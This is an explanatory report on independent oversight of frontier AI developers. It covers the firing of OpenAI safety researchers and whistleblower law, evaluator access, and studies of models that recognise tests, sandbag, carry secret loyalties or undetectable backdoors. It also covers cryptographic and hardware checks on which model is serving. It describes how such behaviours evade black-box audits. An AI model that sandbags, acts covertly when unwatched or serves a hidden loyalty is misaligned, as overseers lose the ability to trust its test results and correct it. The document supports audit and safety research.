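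On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its thinking. While looking for the source, OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. All three deny ever giving confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

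Each of the three reports being given a different explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he says "was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Both men say leaders cited the disappearing messages. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed the access for recruiting, had asked for it to be removed nearly a year earlier, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman then told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang had done wrong.

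On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside assessors into the company, keep its models' reasoning readable, and continue letting its researchers talk to researchers elsewhere. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a further request for clear rules about outside contact, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

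OpenAI's research leaders, not the committee, answered publicly, in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces in full. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and agreed with the letter about keeping models' reasoning readable. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI also told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI has not said publicly which rules each person broke.

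### What outsiders can establish

Both sides accept that Korbak's job included talking to METR and that Signal was used without OpenAI's approval. They disagree about what the three disclosed and why OpenAI fired them. It is harder to establish what they disclosed because the messages were set to disappear, which destroyed evidence that might have cleared the three or confirmed the company's suspicions. Disappearing messages are a poor choice for conversations that an employer might later ask about, though they may well be, as Korbak says, a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

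OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a normal reason for not telling the public. But the three say the company never gave them a written explanation either, and privacy doesn't account for that. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them directly. The company could also show its records to an independent reviewer, who could check what the policy said at the time and whether other employees who used Signal for work had kept their jobs.

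On the public evidence, the dismissals could have been a pretext, a justified response to serious breaches, or an overreaction during a leak hunt. Balesni himself is unsure. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

Later events support each side a little. In November OpenAI chose METR, which the three had feared it would drop, as one of its four outside assessors. But on 29 October twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the firings. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their letter cites a New York Times account of two other employees. Months before the Hugging Face attack, these two had warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The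 executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers also complained that when OpenAI answered their earlier letter in August, it left out these warnings.

If that account is accurate, the two employees had the information and lacked only the authority to act on it. The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, note that Democrats will control both houses of Congress and their subpoena power from 3 January 2027.

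### Whom the law protects

California and the European Union now protect some people who report dangers at AI companies. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. Congress does not appear to have passed it, and it will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress convenes in January.

| | California (SB 53), from January 2026 | EU (AI Act and Whistleblower Directive), from August 2026 | US federal bill |
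|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Employees and independent contractors |
| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, serious dangers the company has not properly addressed, and weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology |
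| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | The employer or public authorities; the public only in limited cases | Federal agencies, Congress and managers |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, defining it as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An older California law protects employees generally, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law.

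SB 53 would probably have helped Korbak, Balesni and Wang only in part. METR and Greenblatt are not on its list of recipients, so talking to them was not protected. Warnings the three gave their own managers could be protected if they reasonably believed that unreadable models posed a danger as large as the law requires. Korbak and Balesni's work probably makes them covered employees, but Wang's status is less certain. If an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. A court hearing such a case could also order OpenAI to produce records that the public has not seen.

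The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter, but a report doesn't go to any officer or director accused in it. This would have been useful to OpenAI's directors in 2023, who depended on screenshots that one executive had collected.

### Secrecy and silence

Developers have good reasons to guard their designs, which would be very valuable to competitors and foreign governments. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the recent arrest of a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. Some leaks could also make AI more dangerous by leading other companies to copy a method that makes models more capable but harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried publicly about starting a race to do so. A company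 that suspects a leak has to be able to investigate its own staff, including those who work on safety.

When employees are afraid to speak up, their silence is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose five employees would know about a serious problem if there were one, and each would have an independent 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one would report it is 83%. If a few unexplained dismissals cut each person's chance of reporting to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 23%. An overseer who began with a 20% suspicion of a serious problem and then heard nothing could lower it to about 4% in the first case but only to 16% in the second, and the silence alone wouldn't show which case applied.

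This harm doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. Employees who can't tell which rule their colleagues broke will sensibly avoid anything that resembles what those colleagues did, including conversations the company wants them to have. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders. He isn't neutral, but their fear would be natural even if every dismissal were justified.

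Clear rules about what employees can share would reduce the fear without giving up much secrecy. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR's embedded staff, except in categories it considers too likely to leak, such as model architectures. Employees can follow that rule without guessing. But in the dispute at OpenAI, the architecture was the safety issue, and an evaluator who isn't allowed to ask about it could miss why a model's reasoning had become unreadable. The evaluator could still measure how much reasoning the model does without writing it down, and report the result without revealing the design.

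An evaluator may also be barred from publishing what employees tell it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, under which Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to attest. Employees can therefore tell Apollo where to look, but Apollo needs enough access to the records and the model to confirm their warnings.

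## How much access an evaluator needs

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim they have to check. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of what outsiders can learn from each kind of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine or alter the model's weights and internal activity. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include, for example, the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers the documents, data, code and people around the model.

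### What each kind of access can settle

A black-box test is most informative when the model fails it. If a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent even once, an evaluator can reject the claim that it never does so without seeing the weights. A pass is much weaker evidence. If a model misbehaves on one question in 100,000, an evaluator who asks 10,000 randomly chosen questions has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, while a service that answers ten million questions a day would produce it about 100 times a day. The odds are worse for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, because the evaluator would have to guess the trigger. A black-box tester also can't study a model separately from its filters, so a refusal may reveal nothing about what the model would do without them.

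White-box access gives an evaluator better evidence that a model lacks a given behavior or ability. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An evaluator without access to the internals can only compare the chatbot's conversations with conservatives and liberals. White-box access also lets the evaluator check whether the model's internal activity contains information about the user's politics. If a good search finds none, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. A few examples are often enough to restore abilities that safety training had suppressed, which would refute a developer's claim that the model lacks them.

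Even an evaluator who knows a model's weights perfectly may not know what the developer did. Staff might have disclosed results selectively or trained the model on the test's answers. Outside-the-box access can settle such questions if the records exist and the developer hands over all of them. It also helps evaluators choose their own tests, since they can start with whatever the developer's staff left out of theirs.

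| Access | Can confirm | Can refute | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | That the model has an ability, or that a filter blocks particular requests | "The model never does this", with a single counterexample | Rare or triggered behaviour, the cause of a failure, and the developer's conduct |
| White-box | That a known mechanism is present, and roughly what the model can do at its best | "The model can't do this", if brief fine-tuning brings the ability back | Whether customers get the same weights, and what the developer knew |
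| Outside-the-box | That the developer ran the tests it described and reported the results it recorded | "We published every result" or "the test answers weren't in the training data" | Behaviour nobody tested, and records the developer withheld or never kept |

### From access levels to assurance levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a further kind of access. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In a few days, evaluators can run tests they have already built, but they can't design new ones for that particular model or repeat the ones that went wrong.

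Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels. At the lowest, AL1, the evaluator can query several checkpoints, including versions without refusal training, read the model's unedited reasoning and turn off the filters. This is far more than a customer gets, and enough to find obvious dangers that the filters would hide. AL2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, the model's probabilities for each word and a detailed description of the developer's own tests, so the evaluator can look for abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't reveal. AL3 adds the model's internal activity, a breakdown of the training data and the developer's full test reports, so the evaluator can compare published claims with the records. They argue that developers could offer AL2 today, and report that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box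 methods on any closed model.

Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how confident a reader can be in the conclusion. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how dishonest the developer could be without making the audit unreliable.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | Possible now |
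| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | During 2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or the hardware | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

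At AAL-1, auditors rely on API access and largely take the developer's statements at face value. AAL-2 adds grey-box access, staff interviews, repeats of some of the developer's tests and a check that the audited model is the deployed one. At AAL-3, auditors have white-box access and may examine any decision. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections, checks on the chips and several audit teams that are independent of one another. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced.

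Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for companies that spend billions on chips. A more serious limitation is that both levels they recommend assume the developer isn't actively deceiving its auditors. An overseer who wants an audit because of the testimony about OpenAI's leaders would need AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues call very difficult today.

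### Volkswagen on the road

The best-known case of a company cheating on a test was discovered without anything like AAL-3. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars around California with instruments on the exhaust pipes to measure emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed the official laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

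Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. In September 2015, when American regulators refused to approve its next diesels, it admitted that its software recognised the laboratory test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test.

The engineers succeeded without ever seeing the code, partly because the software checked for a few fixed signals that an ordinary drive didn't produce. The cars also polluted on nearly every journey, so a short trip was enough to catch them. Nitrogen oxides are easy to measure, and the law set a limit to compare them with. Anyone could get one of the cars, and Volkswagen couldn't quickly change it without being noticed.

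The road test showed that the cars weren't clean in normal use, but not why. To find out why, regulators needed the power to keep Volkswagen's new cars off the market.

AI evaluators have few of these advantages. The behaviour they worry about most may be rare, and no instrument measures deceptiveness. A developer can recognise an evaluator's account and edit the system within minutes. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The closest equivalent to a road test would be a study of real users' conversations, but the developer holds those and has some duty to keep them private.

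### When the model recognises the test

AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised the test. This can happen because training rewards models for identifying the kind of situation they are in. They can use any clue in the text, such as an implausible company name or a password that is suspiciously easy to find in a file. This evaluation awareness is a problem when it makes the model behave better than it would in real use.

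Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outsiders can no longer use black-box tests to deal with models' awareness of being tested. Its best evidence comes from a project with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and counted how often it then acted covertly, for example by deliberately withholding relevant information. When they removed its remarks about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, so an evaluator who saw only o3's behaviour in the unedited test would have underestimated the problem by almost half. When they inserted such remarks in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

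Editing a model's reasoning requires access that customers don't have, and reading the reasoning isn't always enough. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and, in 6.5% of cases, found signs of evaluation awareness that didn't appear in the model's text. The text mentioned a possible test in only 0.8% of cases. When Anthropic turned down the internal signals associated with being tested, certain kinds of bad behaviour increased somewhat.

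Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's unedited reasoning, its internal activity and versions with fewer safeguards, and to be able to fine-tune it. If a developer steers its model during its own tests, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. More generally, it wants them to get whatever access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it.

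Apollo has an interest here because its business is evaluating models, and it wrote the piece with AVERI, Brundage's organisation, which promotes auditing. But much of the evidence comes from developers, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate how often their models recognise tests. Apollo goes further than this evidence when it says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness materially affects every black-box result. That assumption may be prudent when a model passes a test, but it matters much less when a model fails, because the model has still done something dangerous even if it suspected a test.

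### What happened when auditors searched

Steering helps an evaluator who already knows what to look for. Several experiments have tried the harder task of finding a hidden behaviour without knowing what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue the concealed goal of pleasing the automated scoring systems used in training, even where the scores were mistaken. Four teams who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. The Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, points out that most outside auditors can also only query the models they audit.

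This result supports giving evaluators deeper access, but the experiment was small. It used one model with one hidden goal, and the only team without access may have been unlucky. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two they needed.

The UK AI Security Institute later gave a team the weights without the data. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. An attacking team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests. The other three were honest, though the attackers gave two of them harmless quirks that might look suspicious, such as switching languages. A defending team of similar size had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

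In the first phase, the defenders spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified one model out of five correctly, while coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. They were over 90% confident that each of the honest models was sandbagging, and they named one of the two sandbaggers as "the only model that should be deployed". The probes would have led them to somewhat better answers, but the probes had also raised false alarms about the quirks, and the team didn't trust them.

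The defenders then got 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. This time they judged two of the five models correctly. They caught the sandbagger they had recommended and cleared one honest model, but became less sure about the other sandbagger, which they had correctly flagged before. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of the task was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

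For many purposes, an overseer doesn't have to establish whether a model was hiding anything. Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, for example, needs to know what it can do at its best. Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for this reason, but caution that underperformance planted by researchers may be easier to remove than underperformance that a model develops on its own. Their result is also weak evidence about average success rates, because the study had only one team of defenders and the rules stopped that team from working out which public models the attackers had started from.

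*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, using 56 purpose-built models that were trained not to confess. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a particular country. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and was allowed ten guesses per investigation. With ordinary chat alone, the agent guessed the behaviour correctly in 35.5% of investigations. The most successful tool raised this to 58%. It used another AI model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, and needed no access to the internals.

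White-box tools did less well. On one group of comparatively easy models they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, and on another group they made almost no difference. A tool meant to steer models towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%. The agent often underused its tools or failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a better investigator might use the same tools more effectively. Some of the most successful techniques also need more access than "black-box" suggests, since an ordinary chat window doesn't let users remove the chat format or write the start of the model's answer.

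Given these results, Apollo's argument holds only in a narrower form. Outsiders need deep access to fine-tune a model and to check for things they know how to recognise, such as awareness of a test. It is much less clear that they can use the weights and today's tools to find a behaviour nobody has described to them. The auditors who did best at finding such behaviour also had the training data.

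### Secret loyalties

An overseer should worry most about hidden behaviour that serves someone's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told. The actor might be a foreign government or an executive at the company that built the model.

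In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering contested political questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The explanation is plausible, and the loyalty wasn't very secret, since users could see the searches. But nobody could have told from the answers alone whether the behavior was accidental or deliberate.

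Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish secret loyalties from two simpler kinds of tampering. A model with a general political bias shows it in many answers, so standard tests can detect the bias fairly easily. A backdoored model misbehaves only when it meets its trigger. A fully loyal model would need no trigger and would look for chances to help its master in any situation. Banerjee and Aarne think current models aren't capable enough to scheme in this way, but that they may be soon.

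In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a more limited version. They trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen-2.5, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit that politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise, they behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to bring it out, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

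The researchers then tried five black-box techniques with different amounts of advance knowledge. Auditors never detected the secret loyalty when they knew only that one was possible, or when they also knew what kind of user would activate it. Some techniques worked once auditors knew the politician's name, and the best succeeded in 17% of attempts. An auditor could in principle test every plausible beneficiary, but each would take many conversations, and many people might want a loyal AI.

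Examining the training data worked better. Another AI model read 100 conversations sampled from each training set and rated how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, meaning that it taught the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When the share was about 3%, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are small, but one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. Charnock and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about clumsy tampering when they say that backdoors remain very hard to detect with black-box access, even for an evaluator who has the full dataset.

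An auditor with access to the training data could still miss skilled tampering. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If a training set contained a billion documents, an auditor who read a million of them at random would have about a 22% chance of finding any of the 250. Automated filters can check every document, but Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker may be able to write training data that looks innocent.

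A developer that planted a loyalty in its model could leave the incriminating files out of the data it shows auditors. Data access is therefore a better defence against outside saboteurs and rogue employees than against a dishonest chief executive, unless someone can prove that the data shown produced the weights.

### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

Even complete and honest records would not always be enough. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection of the finished model will reveal.

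"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves separately that a backdoor can be hidden from black-box and white-box inspectors. A black-box inspector could compare the clean and backdoored versions of a model for as long as is practical and never find an input on which they differ. This proof applies very widely and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption online banking already relies on. A white-box inspector could have every weight and all the training data and still be unable to tell whether the model had a backdoor. The white-box proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer, as much of modern cryptography does. It covers only some simple kinds of model, not large language models.

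The theorem shows that even a thorough expert inspection of a model's weights can't rule out a backdoor. Inspection is still worthwhile, because the proof concerns a skilled trainer who sets out to cheat, and many of the failures an overseer cares about are accidents, shortcuts or crude tampering, which inspectors can catch. The proof also concerns only inspection after training. Someone who supervised the training, or could replay it and compare the results, would have evidence that the theorem doesn't cover.

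Detection isn't always necessary either. In the British experiment, fine-tuning restored a sandbagger's performance whether or not anyone had identified the sandbagging. Fine-tuning wouldn't reliably remove a backdoor, since Goldwasser and her colleagues showed that some can survive further training. But for certain simple tasks, she and others later found ways to remove backdoors without detecting them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a more general precaution called AI control, in which the people running a model accept that it might be compromised, monitor what it does and block dangerous actions.

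### Why developers limit access

Developers say their main concern is leaks, both of the weights and of other information. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal parts of its design, and that an evaluator's notes on how to get past a filter would help attackers. Evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Deeper evaluations also take up employees' time and can delay a release.

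Casper and colleagues suspect less respectable motives too, since a thorough audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to lawsuits. They cite Google's 2021 claim, made while lobbying the EU over its AI law, that methods such as testing inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to source code for checking how an AI system performs. *AuditBench* suggests that black-box methods sometimes beat the alternatives available today, but "always" is hard to defend after the experiment in which the only team limited to queries was the only one to fail.

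The fear of leaks is reasonable, but other industries have found ways to manage it. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators submit their analyses through an interface. One proposal is to give evaluators a mock model for developing their tests, then run the tests on the real one. For work that needs unrestricted access, evaluators can come to the developer's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors go to nuclear sites. Merging companies often let a small "clean team" see the most confidential material and keep its members out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Contracts and professional penalties can reduce the remaining risk, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

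Some of these protections weaken the audit. If evaluators work through the developer's interface, the developer may be able to see which tests they run and train the next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments in which the developer can't observe or influence the testing. These are harder to build than a locked room. So far, developers and evaluators have tried them only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

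Some requests will still be too risky to grant, and a developer that turns one down isn't necessarily hiding anything. Brundage and colleagues propose that a neutral party settle disputes over access quickly, and that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a developer refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. An unjustified refusal is stronger evidence than ordinary silence, because the developer knows what the auditor asked for and has chosen not to show it. The public can take the refusal into account only if the auditor is free to report it.

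## Checking claims with cryptography and secure hardware

A developer worried about leaks can sometimes prove a claim about its model without revealing the weights. For example, it can prove that the model serving customers is the same one an evaluator tested. The methods differ greatly in cost and in whom the overseer has to trust instead of the developer.

### From a fingerprint to a running server

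Suppose an evaluator tested a model in March, and in June a regulator wants to know whether customers still get that model.

The developer starts by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a commitment as locking a large piece of data into a short fingerprint. A common method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The developer cuts the weights into chunks, hashes each chunk, then hashes the results in pairs until one string, the fingerprint, remains. If the developer later has to reveal one chunk out of a billion, it can use about 30 of the intermediate hashes to show that the chunk was part of the committed weights.

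The fingerprint stops the developer from swapping the weights unnoticed, but it doesn't show whether the weights are any good. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for checking answers from commercial models, cites an attack called Hollow-LLM. A provider commits to weights that are largely zeros or simple patterns, so that a nominally huge model does very little computation. Later proofs would still succeed because the provider is using the weights it committed to.

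The evaluator therefore has to test the model behind that fingerprint and publish the results with the fingerprint. The evaluator can confirm that the test machine holds the right weights by using hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about which program and data it is running. In June the chips in the serving machines sign the same kind of statement, and the customer's software compares the fingerprint in it with the one the evaluator published. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, stresses that customers need to get the fingerprint from someone they trust. If they get it from the service they are checking, they cannot independently identify the model.

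| Step | What it establishes | Whom the overseer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes a fingerprint | The developer can't later present other weights under the same fingerprint | The developer, about what the weights are and how it made them |
| An evaluator tests the model with that fingerprint | The test results belong to those weights | The evaluator, and the maker of the chip in the test machine |
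| The serving chips sign a statement with the same fingerprint | The machine that answered had loaded the same weights | The chip's maker, whoever reviewed the serving program, and anyone who can physically reach the machine |

A model's answers depend on more than its weights. None of xAI's changes to Grok's instructions in 2025 required new weights, so a fingerprint of the weights alone would not have detected them. Song's design also commits the developer to its hidden prompts and its rule for picking each word, but separate filters would need their own fingerprints. The protocol covers only machines that somebody checks. A developer could serve the tested model to customers and run a different one for its own staff, and no outsider could request a signature from the second machine.

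### Proving an answer mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the chip in this protocol. It convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the weights with a given fingerprint produce a given answer to a given prompt.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, *A* and *B*, in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. To check a claimed product *C*, someone can pick a random column of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes 300 million. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems for AI mostly use a more elaborate protocol called sumcheck, in which the prover answers random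 challenges about a very long sum. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. Commitments to the weights and the intermediate results let the checker verify the calculation without seeing either.

The developer does most of the work. It has to redo the model's arithmetic in whole numbers and account for every intermediate value. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a model with 32 billion parameters produces about 600 billion such values for a text of 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

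The system zkLLM, published in 2024, handled models of up to 13 billion parameters and took 803 seconds to prove one pass over a prompt of 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) ran it on a 7-billion-parameter model and measured 388 seconds to make the proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

In early November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, which proves that answers came from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That model has about 400 billion parameters and uses roughly 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one high-end graphics processor (GPU). An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó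 un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Other systems save work by proving less. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 blocks. In their only run at that size, they proved five of the blocks, so cheating confined to one block would probably have gone undetected. Solberg's Sable covers whole replies, including how the model picked each word and where it stopped, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Someone who collected about 20,000 of its proofs could work out secret weights, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are already public.

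| System | Largest model proved | Reported speed | Does it hide the weights? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds | Yes | Xia and colleagues |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | About 110 tokens a second | Yes, but not the architecture | Help Net Security, Infobae |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | No | Solberg |
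| Seal, Then Sample (2026) | 70 billion | 5 of 163 blocks in 1,259 seconds | No | Song |
| FlashProve-Next (2026) | 0.6 billion, for a complete reply at full strength | One reply in about 570 seconds | Yes, though part of the security proof is unfinished | Song |

These speeds come from different machines and different tasks, so they are a poor guide to which method is best.

FlashProve's headline figures also need qualifying. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than an ordinary conversation. Solberg notes that each proof covers a single generated token by default. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard, but Ticong points out that passing this check doesn't establish how the text was generated.

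The looser standard exists because the proof covers a whole-number version of the model, while companies serve models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Anthropic's researchers scored 192 ordinary replies, and none matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A low rate of disagreement could explain this. Solberg reports that the two versions disagreed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts. If disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times. An honest developer using today's service could therefore fail the strict check. The developer could serve the whole-number version instead, with some loss of quality. Two of the models Solberg converted lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. The evaluator would then have to test the whole-number version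 too, since customers would be using it.

Song takes the opposite approach, leaving the service as it is. The proof allows for rounding and examines a random sample of the computation. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the words in every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model, which would corrupt nearly everything. These settings offer very little to an overseer who fears that a developer has tampered with a few sensitive answers, and Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system doesn't protect against.

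The remaining obstacle is the cost of computing the proofs. FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary processing. Sable needs 41 to 50 times, which Solberg prices at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. At a ratio of 100, proving 1% of all replies would double a developer's computing bill. Song suggests proving about 1% of replies, chosen at random after the developer has committed to all of them.

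### What a secure chip adds and what it assumes

Secure hardware requires much less extra computation because the chip runs the model normally. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the program and data it loads, then signs the hash, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate. The chip also encrypts its working memory so that the machine's operator can't read or alter it.

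*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks in such a sealed environment. The developer supplies the weights and the evaluator supplies the questions. Neither sees the other's material, which addresses the developer's fear of leaks and stops it from watching the evaluator's tests.

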